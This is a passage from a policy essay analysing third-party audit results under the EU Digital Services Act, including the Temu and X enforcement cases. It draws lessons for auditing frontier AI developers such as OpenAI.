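Some of this improvement may come from auditors who stopped giving conclusions, because KPMG's percentages exclude obligations on which an auditor reached no conclusion. Suppose auditors judged 100 obligations in the first year and found 11 negative, then declined to judge five of those 11 in the second year. The negative share would fall from 11% to about 6% (6 out of 95) without any company behaving better. The positive share would rise only to 76%, so this can't explain the whole change. Four services also joined in the second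 round, and they may have been better or worse than the rest.

Auditors reached very different kinds of conclusions depending on what the obligation asked for:

| Obligation | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a contact point for authorities | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tell people promptly what happened to their report of illegal content | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
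| Protect minors | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Avoid manipulative design | 50% | 30% | 5% | 15% |
| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce systemic risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

The first two obligations are easy to check, and auditors were willing to give a clear pass or fail. On systemic risks, they mostly passed the company and added comments. This is probably because a late notification is easier to prove than a poor risk assessment, not because platforms are much better at protecting elections than at sending notifications. Frontier AI audits could easily follow the same pattern, with firm findings on deadlines but only mild comments on dangerous models.

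Some of the differences must come from the auditors. Under the Commission's rules, an overall opinion is negative only if the conclusion on at least one obligation is negative. X received no negative conclusions in the second round, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. Facebook and Instagram had the same problem, and their auditor gave no overall opinion. One auditor gave a platform a negative conclusion on manipulative design, citing its endless scrolling and time-limited offers. Endless scrolling is common on other platforms, but no other auditor reached a negative conclusion on that obligation.

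Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in the first round and the highest share of any service in the second, although it kept the same auditor. KPMG's counting method exaggerates the change. Wikipedia's auditor judged whole articles of the Act, and KPMG applied each judgment to every obligation in the article, so one failure can count several times.

An audit conclusion of "positive with comments" doesn't always lead to action. BDO gave X this conclusion on telling users about independent bodies that settle disputes. X replied in its *BDO audit implementation report* (2025) that BDO had recommended no measures because X already had a process in place.

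### The third round

Companies began publishing the third round of reports in late 2026, and not all of them were available when Scott and Jahangir reviewed them on 1 December for *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026). Auditors now also check the commitments that platforms made under a code of conduct on disinformation, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

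The protection of minors has changed most. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on what it expects, and most companies now compare their practices with them. Snapchat, for instance, now also considers the risks that children under 13 get onto the service and that criminals recruit young users. Pornhub again refused to verify every visitor's age, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

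FTI made the kind of judgment about acceptable risk that most auditors had avoided in the first round. The guidelines probably made this easier, because an auditor can now cite a text that the platform didn't write. But they can't be the whole reason, since FTI had also judged X's handling of risk before any such text existed. Pornhub's second failure also shows how little an audit can do alone, because FTI can repeat its finding every year but can't make Pornhub change.

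### What the regulator's investigators found

The Commission does have that power, and its investigations have examined substance more closely than most of the audits have. In May 2026 it fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for inadequately assessing the risk from illegal products. In November it reached a preliminary view that Temu's safeguards were also too weak (Lewis Silkin, *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act*, 2026). Temu has a right to reply before any final decision.

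According to the Commission, Temu requires test reports for only a small share of products and often doesn't check the reports it does require. Temu treats toys and electronics as high-risk but doesn't give them priority in physical inspections. When it punishes a seller, it closes one shop, and the seller can carry on through others. An auditor who checked only whether Temu had a testing rule, a list of high-risk products and a system of sanctions would have found all three. Nobody can compare the Commission's findings with those of Temu's auditor in the second round, because Temu had not published an audit report by December 2025.

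Government investigators are slow. The European Commission took two years after opening its case against X to impose its first fine, €120 million for breaching transparency rules, and the part of the case about systemic risk was still open then.

The Commission has since put private auditors to better use by having them check specific repairs. X had to propose a plan to fix its advertising archive and give researchers access to public data. The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance* reports that an external auditor will check the result, and that X must carry out any recommendations in full. Temu has four months to carry out a similar plan, also subject to an outside audit, according to Fakti.bg's *EC*. These audits cover narrow questions that the regulator has already defined, and the company can't ignore the findings the way X ignored FTI's.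 The board of national regulators still considered X's audit arrangements insufficient, so this approach is not yet proven.

None of this shows that users are safer. Scott and Jahangir note that the reports cover how companies measure up against the Act's list of risks, but not whether people are protected. In the Gujarat pollution trial, researchers could test for an effect on pollution itself because they measured what came out of the factories. Nobody has yet compared similar platforms with and without audits, and doing so would be difficult because every large platform must have one.

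### What carries over to AI

Brundage and colleagues complain that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. This fairly describes current practice, but part of the gap exists because auditors in those fields have things to work with that AI auditors lack.

Accident records are the most important evidence of which safety rules matter. Aviation authorities can trace a rule to the crash that led to it, and ruptured implants led inspectors to the French breast implant maker PIP even though its paperwork was in order. AI developers have had serious incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, but no catastrophe of the kind their safety frameworks are meant to prevent. Auditors therefore can't yet tell from experience which clauses matter most. Reports of near misses would help, as they do in aviation, and laws such as California's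 have begun to require reports of some incidents.

Financial auditors and device inspectors also have agreed measures. An auditor can confirm a bank balance, and a laboratory can identify the gel in a device. No comparable test can show that a model won't help someone make a weapon. Audits under the Digital Services Act suggest that auditors who lack a measure will accept the company's own or check only procedure. An AI regulator should therefore publish its own benchmarks before the first audit, even if they are crude, and revise them in response to auditors' objections.

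Such benchmarks will become outdated quickly, because an AI developer may replace its best model within months, while an aircraft design can stay in service for decades. Rules about evidence last longer, because an auditor can still obtain records directly from their source, arrive unannounced or ask who approved a release even when the model is completely different.

Audits are also easier to weaken when only a few firms carry them out. Three accounting firms carried out 17 of the first 19 platform audits, and because of one position paper from their coalition, auditors reached no conclusion on important obligations at several companies. Frontier AI has fewer developers and very few qualified auditors, so a similar agreement among auditors could weaken every audit. A law should define when an auditor may decline to reach a conclusion, rather than leaving auditors to settle this among themselves.

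Compulsory access would improve on the present arrangements, in which AI developers negotiate what each evaluator may see, but the law also has to specify what auditors must test. The platforms' auditors had a legal right to all relevant data, including data about algorithms, yet most gave no opinion on how the algorithms worked.

The standard also has to define what the audit covers. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexual images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, finds that none of X's three yearly risk reports assessed Grok as a risk, although X had built it into the platform. Scott and Jahangir have a slightly different reading of the latest report, which they find does mention that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but mostly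 describes them as made elsewhere. An AI developer could leave out an internal model in the same way, so the auditor should start from a list of everything the company runs and make the company justify each omission.

OpenAI will soon face these audits. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, because it can search the web to answer a question. The extra duties apply from January 2027 and cover risks such as illegal content and harm to minors, mental health, elections and public security, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act*. OpenAI will have to hire an auditor to judge ChatGPT against each obligation, and the report will be public. The audit won't check whether OpenAI keeps the promises in its Preparedness Framework. It would also reveal little about ChatGPT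 if the auditor declined to examine the model and gave no opinion on algorithms.
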